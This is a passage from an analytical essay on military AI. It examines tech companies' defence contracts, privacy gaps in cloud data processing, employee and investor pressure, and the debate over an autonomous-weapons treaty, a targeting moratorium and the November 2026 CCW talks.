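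Google defended its 2025 principles by pointing to rivalry between states. In the post announcing them, Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Many people who dislike military AI would still rather see the United States ahead of China in it, but a democracy can lead in AI and still rule out some weapons, as many did with landmines. The old principles also did not prevent Google from helping a democracy under attack. In 2022, while they were in force, it protected Ukrainian government websites against cyberattacks.

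Jeff Bezos of Amazon made the third argument in October 2018, the month Google dropped out of the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. He said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. A more general version of the argument is that refusing only changes who the supplier is. This has mostly been true, since Palantir stepped in after Google, and OpenAI after Anthropic.

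Replacing a supplier takes time, though, and the replacement may be worse or more expensive, so a refusal can delay a programme and make officials explain themselves. One refusal also forced OpenAI to publish parts of its contract that it might otherwise have kept private. The larger problem is that each company can argue that another would take its place. If they all do, the outcome looks inevitable even though each of them helped to produce it. The Guiding Principles make no exception for a supplier that somebody else would have replaced.

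### The person in the data

Companies also promise privacy in their policies, and the gap in these promises is easier to miss because they are often true. For example, the privacy notice of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, covers information about its own customers, such as the name, address and payment details of whoever opens an account. The notice excludes the content that customers store or process on the service, which is covered by a separate contract between Amazon and the customer.

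Suppose an intelligence agency records a man's phone calls and stores them with Amazon. He has no account, so the privacy notice does not apply to him. He is not a party to the agency's contract and cannot read it. If he asks Amazon what it holds about him, its standard data-processing terms provide for it to forward his request to the customer, which here is the agency that recorded him.

European law follows the same division. It distinguishes the *controller*, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the *processor*, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. A cloud provider is normally a processor. It must keep the data secure and follow instructions, but the controller must have a lawful reason for collecting the data and respond to people who ask to see it. If the controller is a foreign army acting in its own region, EU data protection law generally doesn't bind it.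 The law also exempts national security work by the EU's own armed forces. In both cases, the law still applies to the cloud provider, but imposes only a processor's lesser duties.

The EU's data protection authorities recognized part of this problem in 2019, when their joint guidance said that Europe must not become a "data haven" for processing that raises unacceptable ethical issues. The complaints against Microsoft in Ireland and the Netherlands will show whether a regulator can act on that principle. If both fail, someone in the man's position would have no obvious way to seek a remedy in Europe.

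In its essay on technology companies at war, Privacy International argues that AI companies' commitments to their users' privacy are "proving impossible to honour" once they have military customers. The problem in the cloud example is different because the man is not a user, so Amazon can comply fully with its privacy notice while the agency listens to his calls. A stricter notice would not help him, but a clause in the customer's contract might if it forbade mass surveillance and gave a third party the right to check compliance.

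Privacy International is more persuasive about how people who *are* users end up in military databases. For example, someone installs a weather app and agrees to share their location. The app's developer sells the data to a broker, who sells it to a government agency. Each sale may comply with the privacy notice before it. Governments used to be limited by rules on direct surveillance and by the labour of processing so much information. Buying from brokers avoids the rules, and AI with rented computing has removed most of the labour. Privacy International therefore wants states to regulate what brokers collect and sell on, and notes that the British government has begun to consult on data brokers and national security.

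### Employees

The protest against Project Maven is still the clearest success by employees. Nearly 4 per cent of the workforce of Google's parent company signed the protest letter, and according to Kelleher, dozens resigned, more than other reporters counted.

Google has not given way to its employees like that since. On 16 April 2024 employees occupied offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of Google's cloud business, to demand an end to Project Nimbus. Police arrested nine. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, saying that each had personally taken part in disrupting work. The organisers said that some had only watched.

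In April 2026 hundreds of Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. They were well under 1 per cent of a workforce that had grown to about 190,000. They wanted all classified work excluded because neither they nor most of their managers could find out what the military did with a model on a secret network, which would make any narrower promise hard to check. In May the Pentagon included Google in its new agreements for classified networks.

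In 2018 Google wanted Project Maven as a way into the military market, and by 2026 it was an established military supplier with much more to lose. Technology companies had since laid off tens of thousands of people, so threats to resign were less effective. The 2018 letter accused the company of acting against its own values, but after the 2025 revision employees had no published prohibition to cite.

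Microsoft dismissed protesters too, including people who had staged a sit-in in the office of its president, Brad Smith, in August 2025. A month later it disabled the Israeli unit's services. The protests may have made the decision more urgent, but Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, which relied partly on people inside Microsoft. Employees who talked to reporters therefore seem to have had more effect than the sit-in.

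In the Anthropic case, employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief supporting the company. The Business and Human Rights Centre quotes their argument that, without public law, the limits developers set "represent a vital safeguard against their catastrophic misuse". Anthropic won in California, but on other grounds, so it is hard to tell from the result how far this argument persuaded the judge.

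Customers can protest as well. According to the same briefing, removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295 per cent after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Without the usual number of removals, this percentage doesn't show how many users OpenAI lost.

### Investors

Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, sold its shares in Palantir, worth about USD 24 million, in October 2024. It feared that Palantir's work for Israel in the occupied Palestinian territories could make Storebrand complicit in breaches of international law, and it said that Palantir had not answered its questions. The stake was about 0.025 per cent of Palantir. By the end of 2025 Palantir's share price had roughly quadrupled, so the sale did Palantir no visible harm, and Storebrand's clients missed about USD 70 million in gains.

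ABP, the pension fund for Dutch government and education workers, is one of the largest in Europe. In 2025 it sold EUR 387 million worth of shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli army uses in Gaza. Campaigners have also pressed ABP over Palantir. The Business and Human Rights Centre reports that large funds in Norway and Switzerland have widened their investment exclusions beyond controversial weapons to include technology companies such as Palantir.

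Selling shares on the stock market takes no money from a company, because another investor buys them. It can raise the company's cost of capital if very many investors refuse to hold the shares, but this has not happened to any of the seventeen companies. An investor who keeps the shares can still vote. In late 2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed a proposal for Microsoft to report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. Microsoft's board opposed the proposal, and it failed. Google's founders hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, so no such proposal can pass there without their support.

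The briefing for pension funds concentrates on companies that are still raising money privately, because investors have more influence over them. The Business and Human Rights Centre, working with the research group Empower and two investor organisations, identified 32 companies whose generative AI has actual or potential military uses. It found that 182 pension funds, 79 of them public, had invested in these companies. Most of this money passes through venture capital firms. The firm, as *general partner*, chooses the investments and usually provides less than 5 per cent of the capital. Pension funds and other *limited partners* provide most of the rest and have little say in where it goes. Unlike buyers on the stock market, they supply money that the companies can spend.

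The figure of 182 is the number of links, regardless of size, so a fund with a few thousand dollars in one company counts the same as one with a billion. The selection is also broad, since it includes any company that markets its AI for future military use, and it lists Anthropic with competitors that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Pension managers have two practical objections to interfering. A sought-after venture firm can take someone else's money, and a limited partner who meddles in management may lose the legal protection that comes with being passive. The briefing answers the second objection well, since limited partners already negotiate fees, reports and lists of excluded investments, and requiring disclosure of military uses is no more intrusive. It answers the first by arguing that a firm's refusal of such terms is a warning sign, and that the norm would shift if several funds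 asked together. The funds would have to be large and ask before committing their money.

The briefing also argues that responsible investment and a fund's duty to its members do not conflict. That may be true over decades, if lawsuits, sanctions or a change in public opinion eventually hurt military AI companies, but it was not true in the fourteen months after Storebrand sold. A pension manager who excludes these companies should be ready to defend the decision to members on moral grounds, even if it lowers their returns.

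## The report's demands and the international talks on rules

PAX and Privacy International direct their main demands at states, because a company that refuses military work on its own mostly leaves that work to a competitor. They want a treaty on autonomous weapons, a moratorium on AI "for the use of force", and protection for personal data in wartime. They also want companies to carry out human rights due diligence on military customers, and investors to use their influence to make sure they do. In most countries, a company or fund could legally ignore these last two requests.

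The treaty and the moratorium are separate proposals. The treaty would be permanent and would cover weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The moratorium would be temporary but much wider, since it would also cover software that only advises.

### Two bans, and rules for the rest

The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control, such as those whose users cannot predict what they will attack, or where and when. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Others would remain legal under rules that might limit what kinds of target they attack and where and how long they search, and require that someone can stop them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for the law of armed conflict, has recommended almost the same structure since 2021.

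Under such a treaty, a warship could keep its Phalanx gun, which shoots at incoming missiles. A Brimstone missile that searches for vehicles might be lawful against a military column in open desert but unlawful beside a village road. A drone that attacks anyone carrying a rifle would be illegal even if it recognised rifles perfectly. Supporters of the ban argue that carrying a rifle does not in itself make someone a lawful target. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and sensors cannot reliably recognise either group. Many supporters also consider it degrading for a machine to kill a person because he matches a pattern.

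The argument from dignity does not justify a treaty that protects a soldier on foot but not the crew of a tank. The practical argument is better, because many civilians look like soldiers from the air, but few drive tanks. This ban would also restrict armies the most. Drone pilots in Ukraine spend much of their time hunting infantry, so a rule that allowed autonomous attacks only on vehicles and equipment would rule out one of the uses commanders want most.

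The treaty would not apply to Lavender, Habsora or the Maven Smart System, because a person formally approves each target. Much of the report's best evidence of civilian harm concerns such systems, which is why PAX and Privacy International also want a moratorium.

### What a moratorium would stop

A government could declare a moratorium for its own forces without waiting for a treaty. If the United States did so, its forces would have to stop using Maven to find and rank targets, though they could keep using AI for payroll, repairs and medical supplies. Analysts would again have to search the video themselves, so the forces would need many more of them or would strike fewer targets. Critics of the bombing in Gaza and Iran would welcome fewer strikes.

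The phrase "for the use of force" is unclear in borderline cases. A language model that summarises ten reports about a building can help to cause a strike, or help to prevent one if a report mentions a school, and the officer cannot know in advance which it will be. It is also unclear what counts as AI. Phalanx follows rules that engineers wrote decades ago, so a moratorium on all automated targeting would cover it but one on machine learning would not.

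Read literally, the phrase could even rule out software that protects civilians. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes warning systems that detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites and can pause an attack. Such a system is part of the use of force, even though it is meant to restrain that force.

Other campaigners have chosen narrower wording. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) asks states to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until rules and guarantees are in place. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, asks states to halt the use of AI "as a basis for target recommendations". The difference between "the" and "a" could matter, because under the first wording an army could claim that a program was only one of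 several grounds for a strike and therefore not *the* basis for it.

The table gives the most natural reading of each proposal, though a government's lawyers might well read them differently.

| Use of AI | Proposed treaty | Moratorium on AI "for the use of force" | Halt on AI as "the basis for targeting decisions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone finds and attacks people by itself | Banned | Stopped | Stopped |
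| A drone follows a vehicle that its operator picked | Allowed | Probably stopped | Probably allowed |
| A program lists suspected militants for officers to approve | Not covered | Stopped | Stopped |
| A language model summarises reports for a targeting officer | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Software pauses an attack when it detects civilians | Not covered | Stopped, if read literally | Allowed |
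| A program plans truck repairs | Not covered | Allowed | Allowed |

SIPRI (2025) finds that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how people work with them and in how mistakes lead to harm. The danger of an autonomous weapon lies in what it does after launch, whereas a decision-support system causes harm through the person who believes it. Experiments suggest that people resist bad advice much better when they can check it. A moratorium that listed particular functions would be easier to follow than one that covers "the use of force". For example, a government could forbid programs that score individuals as suspected militants. That would stop the practice described in the Lavender investigation, and the military would give up far less capability than if it switched off every targeting aid.

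### Two tracks at the UN

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes it as a framework convention, adopted in 1980, whose five protocols each contain rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A new treaty on autonomous weapons could become the sixth. The CCW has 128 member states, which take decisions by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. Even if each government were 99 per cent certain to accept a text, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it is:

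0.99¹²⁸ = 0.28, or 28 per cent

In practice, small states often follow larger ones, and the obstacle is a few determined opponents. The arithmetic still shows why broad support is not enough.

An expert group has done most of the work on the rules since 2017. In 2023 the members told it to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's later drafts described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. They also required human judgement and control, and included possible limits on targets, area and duration. The group agreed a set of elements in September 2026, after the United States and Russia weakened the text considerably.

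The UN General Assembly has a separate track for military AI in general, including decision-support systems. The Netherlands and South Korea started it with a 2024 resolution that asked governments and others for their views. Acheson (2025), writing for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, responded with a paper that has a section on privacy and data. The first informal exchanges followed in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) sets out what the charity asked for there. The June meeting had no power to adopt rules, but it matters to Privacy International because the CCW talks deal with weapons and the law of armed conflict, and leave little room to discuss surveillance or software that advises a person.

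#### What 156 votes meant

PAX and Privacy International cite a 2025 General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons, with 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. Those figures come from the 6 November vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. All UN members sit on the committee, so its votes are usually close to the final result. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

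The United States changed course with this vote, having supported the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023. The resolutions have kept their majority without American support. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a new resolution on 29 October 2026.

The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations", which a government can support without having decided what a treaty should prohibit, so these votes don't show support for a treaty with two bans. A better measure is the count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the CCW's conference in November 2026. Although 98 is well below the resolution's 156 votes, it is about three-quarters of the CCW's membership,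 while 156 is about four-fifths of the UN's.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, had to decide what would follow the expert group's elements. It was the most important event for the report's main demand since PAX and Privacy International finished their research. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of the year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

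On the first day, Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda. The organisers had to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats continued behind closed doors. The fullest account of the bargaining is by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, who favours binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
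|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
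| Saturday, final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority replaced "protocol" with "instrument" in the hope of an agreement. This gave up its main demand, because a protocol binds the states that ratify it, while an instrument can also be a non-binding political declaration. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

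The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The members promised to develop new rules within two years but left open whether these would be binding. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, called the outcome a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026).

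The headlines differed just as much. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) stressed the agreement to go on, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, stressed the delay. Both are fair. The expert group may now draft an instrument, not just collect elements for one, and a later meeting could adopt the draft as a binding protocol. But the United States and Russia can each veto that step, and the November text commits neither to accept any limit.

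The outcome also complicates the moratorium. If governments agreed to stop using targeting software until the CCW adopted rules, Russia could prolong the wait by withholding its consent while its own forces kept using such software. A government that declared a moratorium would need an end date or a condition that it could meet without Russia's consent.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the present framework. States have done this before. After the CCW's members agreed to only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada led talks that produced a ban on anti-personnel mines the next year. When a CCW conference failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started a separate process, and more than 100 states adopted a ban in 2008. The General Assembly could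 also open negotiations by a majority vote.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons that started this way would probably be stronger than anything the CCW can agree, but the governments that buy from most of the seventeen companies in the study would be missing from it. The treaty could still influence those governments. The United States never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, but it hardly used them for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The ban prohibited allies who had joined from helping to lay them, and using them had become embarrassing. Its influence had limits, however, and the United States sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024.

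For PAX, a treaty among willing states would be second best but still of some use. It would bind Dutch, German and British forces if their governments joined, and it could forbid companies in those countries to make parts for banned weapons. It would do little about the concentration of military technology in America.

### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty argue that international humanitarian law already covers every weapon, including future ones. A commander who releases a drone that cannot distinguish a farmer from a soldier breaks the law today. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of each new weapon, and the United States does so under its own policy. On this view, a treaty would do nothing more to restrain reckless commanders and may do harm, because it could ban a weapon that would have killed fewer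 civilians than the artillery used instead. It might also imply that anything it does not mention is allowed.

The argument is strong for the worst cases, because an indiscriminate attack is already a war crime, but weaker for the uses that armies are likely to defend. The duty to take precautions rests on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Suppose an officer sends a drone to search 50 square kilometres for rocket launchers, and three hours later it strikes a lorry that resembles one. The officer decided on the search, but it is debatable whether anyone decided to attack the lorry. Existing law does not limit the area or duration of such a search, and proponents of a treaty want to set limits.

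States have also adopted specific rules in the past where general ones already applied. The CCW's members banned blinding lasers in 1995, although humanitarian law had long prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and no army had yet used such lasers widely in war. Three days after the November conference, Spoljaric (2026), in *No weapon, technology or method of war*, argued for the ICRC before the UN Security Council that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

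#### The American alternative

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main example of a state regulating itself without a treaty. It requires "appropriate" human judgment and realistic tests. The weapon should finish its attack within the area and time the commander intended, or else stop or prompt an operator for new instructions. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The directive exempts some categories from this review, including certain systems that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

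| | Pentagon directive | Treaty that PAX and Privacy International want |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Legal, usually after a senior review | Banned |
| Standard for the human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Meaningful human control |
| Advisory software | Mostly outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Who can change it | The US defence secretary | The member states together |
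| Who checks compliance | The Pentagon | Not settled |

The directive is more detailed than the public policies of many governments that voted for a treaty, and officials can update it faster than 128 states can amend a protocol. Its weakness is that the people it binds can rewrite it. The Pentagon also does not routinely publish the results of senior reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the reviews are.

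American policy around the directive has also become less cautious. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a rapid shift in the US position on military AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" fighting force, according to *Peace Policy* (2026), a University of Notre Dame publication. The Biden administration's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, a set of voluntary principles endorsed by more than 50 states, remains in place, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Yet in February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign a similar non-binding text at a conference in Spain. If Washington is becoming less willing to support voluntary principles too,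 its objection to a treaty is hardly just that it would be legally binding.

### Could anyone check compliance?

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a drone waits for an operator's approval. No army would let a rival's inspectors read its targeting code, and reading it might not help, because the army could load another version after they left. Opponents of a treaty therefore fear that it would restrain countries with free newspapers and independent courts while secretive governments cheated. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

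Campaigners can answer that much of the law of armed conflict has never had inspectors. No international body checks beforehand whether pilots will spare hospitals. Where the rules work, they work through training, military lawyers, allies who refuse to take part and investigations after an attack. A ban on blinding lasers has survived without inspections, partly because few armies badly wanted the weapon.

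Partial checks are also possible. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (2026), from the European think tank cep, proposes disclosure requirements based on how systems behave and a duty to report incidents involving AI. It suggests an EU or NATO standard as an opening offer to other powers. States could also require each weapon to keep a protected record of who approved which target and when. Investigators could use this record after a suspicious strike, as they use an aircraft's flight recorder.

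None of this would catch a government that hides its incidents or falsifies its records. The verification objection is therefore persuasive against a treaty that depends on mutual trust between rivals, such as a limit on nuclear warheads. It is weaker against rules that a state would want its own military to follow anyway. A government loses little by forbidding its army to use weapons that its commanders cannot predict. Giving up weapons that hunt infantry is a real sacrifice, so the danger of cheating matters much more in that case.

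### If the enemy does not stop

Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, accepts that autonomous weapons might prove disastrous in fifty years but says that without them "the Russians will kill us in a year". The Wall Street Journal's *AI Warfare Is at the Point of No Return. What Now?* (2026) quotes his remark from a meeting of arms makers in Kyiv.

This is the hardest objection to answer, because Babenko's country is fighting an invader that helped to block the treaty. The military benefit is also large. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance in the last stage of flight raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10 or 20 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent. On those figures, an army without it would need roughly four to seven times as many drones for the same number of hits. A threatened country may also quickly reconsider a ban.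 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia.

The proposed treaty would restrict less than Babenko warns. A pilot could still pick a tank and let the drone follow it through jamming, and this guidance accounts for most of the gain Bondar describes. The moratorium is easier to criticise because, read broadly, it would stop this guidance too, and it would have no effect on Russia. PAX and Privacy International would have a stronger case if they limited the moratorium to named functions or exempted defence against an armed attack, though any government can describe its war as defensive.

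Fear of a rival can also be an argument for rules. If Russia and Ukraine both use drones that hunt people, neither gains a lasting advantage, and civilians near the front face more danger from both sides. Both countries would be better off if neither used them, but a country that stops alone is worse off. A treaty could help if enough states joined and each could see that the others were complying. Difficulty in verifying compliance therefore makes the rivalry problem worse, and solving either problem would ease the other.

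### Definitions that go out of date

The CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years. In that time, the technology has gone from experimental image recognition to language models that can coordinate a swarm. Critics doubt that diplomats can write a definition that will still fit in 2040. One that is too broad would cover old air-defence guns and perhaps even heat-seeking missiles, while one that is too narrow would ban nothing. China has supported a ban in principle, but its 2022 description of unacceptable weapons covered only those that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch, so an army could escape such a ban by adding an off switch.

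Drafters can reduce the problem by describing what a weapon does rather than how it works. The description "selects and attacks a target without further human action" fits both a radar-seeking drone of the 1980s and one with a neural network. CCW members can also amend the rules at regular review conferences, though the need for consensus makes this slow.

The words "human action" are still a weak point in a functional definition. Suppose a program lists 200 vehicles, an officer approves the whole list with one click and drones attack them over the next day. A person has acted, so the weapons may not count as autonomous, even though the officer knows almost nothing about any single target. The treaty would have to specify what the officer must know about each target and how long an approval remains valid, because better definitions of autonomy cannot solve this problem. Such a rule would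 cover decision support as well as weapons.

### Personal data in wartime

Humanitarian law has detailed rules on when an army may bomb a house, but hardly any on how it may collect and use data about the people inside. Privacy International's (2026) paper on autonomous weapons lists machine learning's effects on privacy, discrimination and the lack of transparency among the dangers. The charity wants states to extend data protection to military AI. Company privacy notices cannot substitute for such rules, because most people in a military database were never the company's customers.

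Under ordinary data protection rules, an army using a system like Lavender would need a legal basis for collecting each kind of data and could not freely reuse information that people gave for another purpose, such as food aid. It would also have to keep the data accurate, delete what it no longer needed and let an independent body examine the system. Events in Afghanistan illustrate the reason for the rule on reuse. When the Taliban took power there in 2021, they gained control of fingerprint and iris records that foreign governments had helped to collect, and many Afghans who had worked with those governments feared the records would expose them.

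Article 36 goes further and wants people to have a right to refuse the use of their personal data in targeting. This could hardly work as an individual right, since civilians under bombardment have no practical way to send a refusal to the enemy's army, and militants would be quick to refuse too. The idea makes more sense as a ban on certain data sources. For instance, states could agree never to use medical files or aid registers to select targets.

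#### How far human rights law applies

The main legal basis for these demands is the right to privacy. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which both the United States and Israel have ratified, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, home or correspondence. Human Rights Watch lists privacy among the rights that autonomous weapons threaten. The International Court of Justice stated in 1996 that the covenant still applies in wartime, and in 2004 it said the same of human rights treaties in general.

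Three limits reduce the protection considerably. A government can suspend the right to privacy in a public emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. When human rights law and the law of armed conflict cover the same act, judges often use the second to interpret the first, so an attack that is lawful in war does not normally breach the right to life. This approach gives judges little guidance on privacy, because the law of armed conflict contains so little about data.

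The third limit is geographical. The United States maintains that the covenant does not bind it outside its own territory. Israel denies that the covenant applies in Gaza and the West Bank, although the International Court of Justice has rejected that position for the occupied territories. The European Court of Human Rights has gradually extended its reach. In 2021 it largely excluded the active fighting of the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia from its jurisdiction, because of the chaos of battle. But in July 2025 it held Russia responsible for attacks across Ukraine, which it regarded as planned and deliberate.

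In surveillance cases, where the spying happens may matter more than where the victim lives. In 2023 the same court ruled that two people outside Britain could rely on the European convention against British intelligence, because any interception or search of their messages would have taken place in Britain. A similar argument might help someone in Gaza if a European army analysed his calls in its own country. It would not help against Israel or the United States, which have not joined the convention.

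Even where the right applies, it allows a good deal of military intelligence gathering. An army can easily justify listening to an enemy commander, but recording most of a population's calls is much harder to defend as necessary and proportionate. The European court has nevertheless accepted bulk interception in peacetime if independent bodies authorise and supervise it. Privacy International's demand is most realistic here. An army cannot tell a suspect that it is watching him, but it can let a cleared inspector check how old its records are and how often they identify the wrong person. Commanders also have reason to want these checks, because outdated information about a building can lead them to strike a school.
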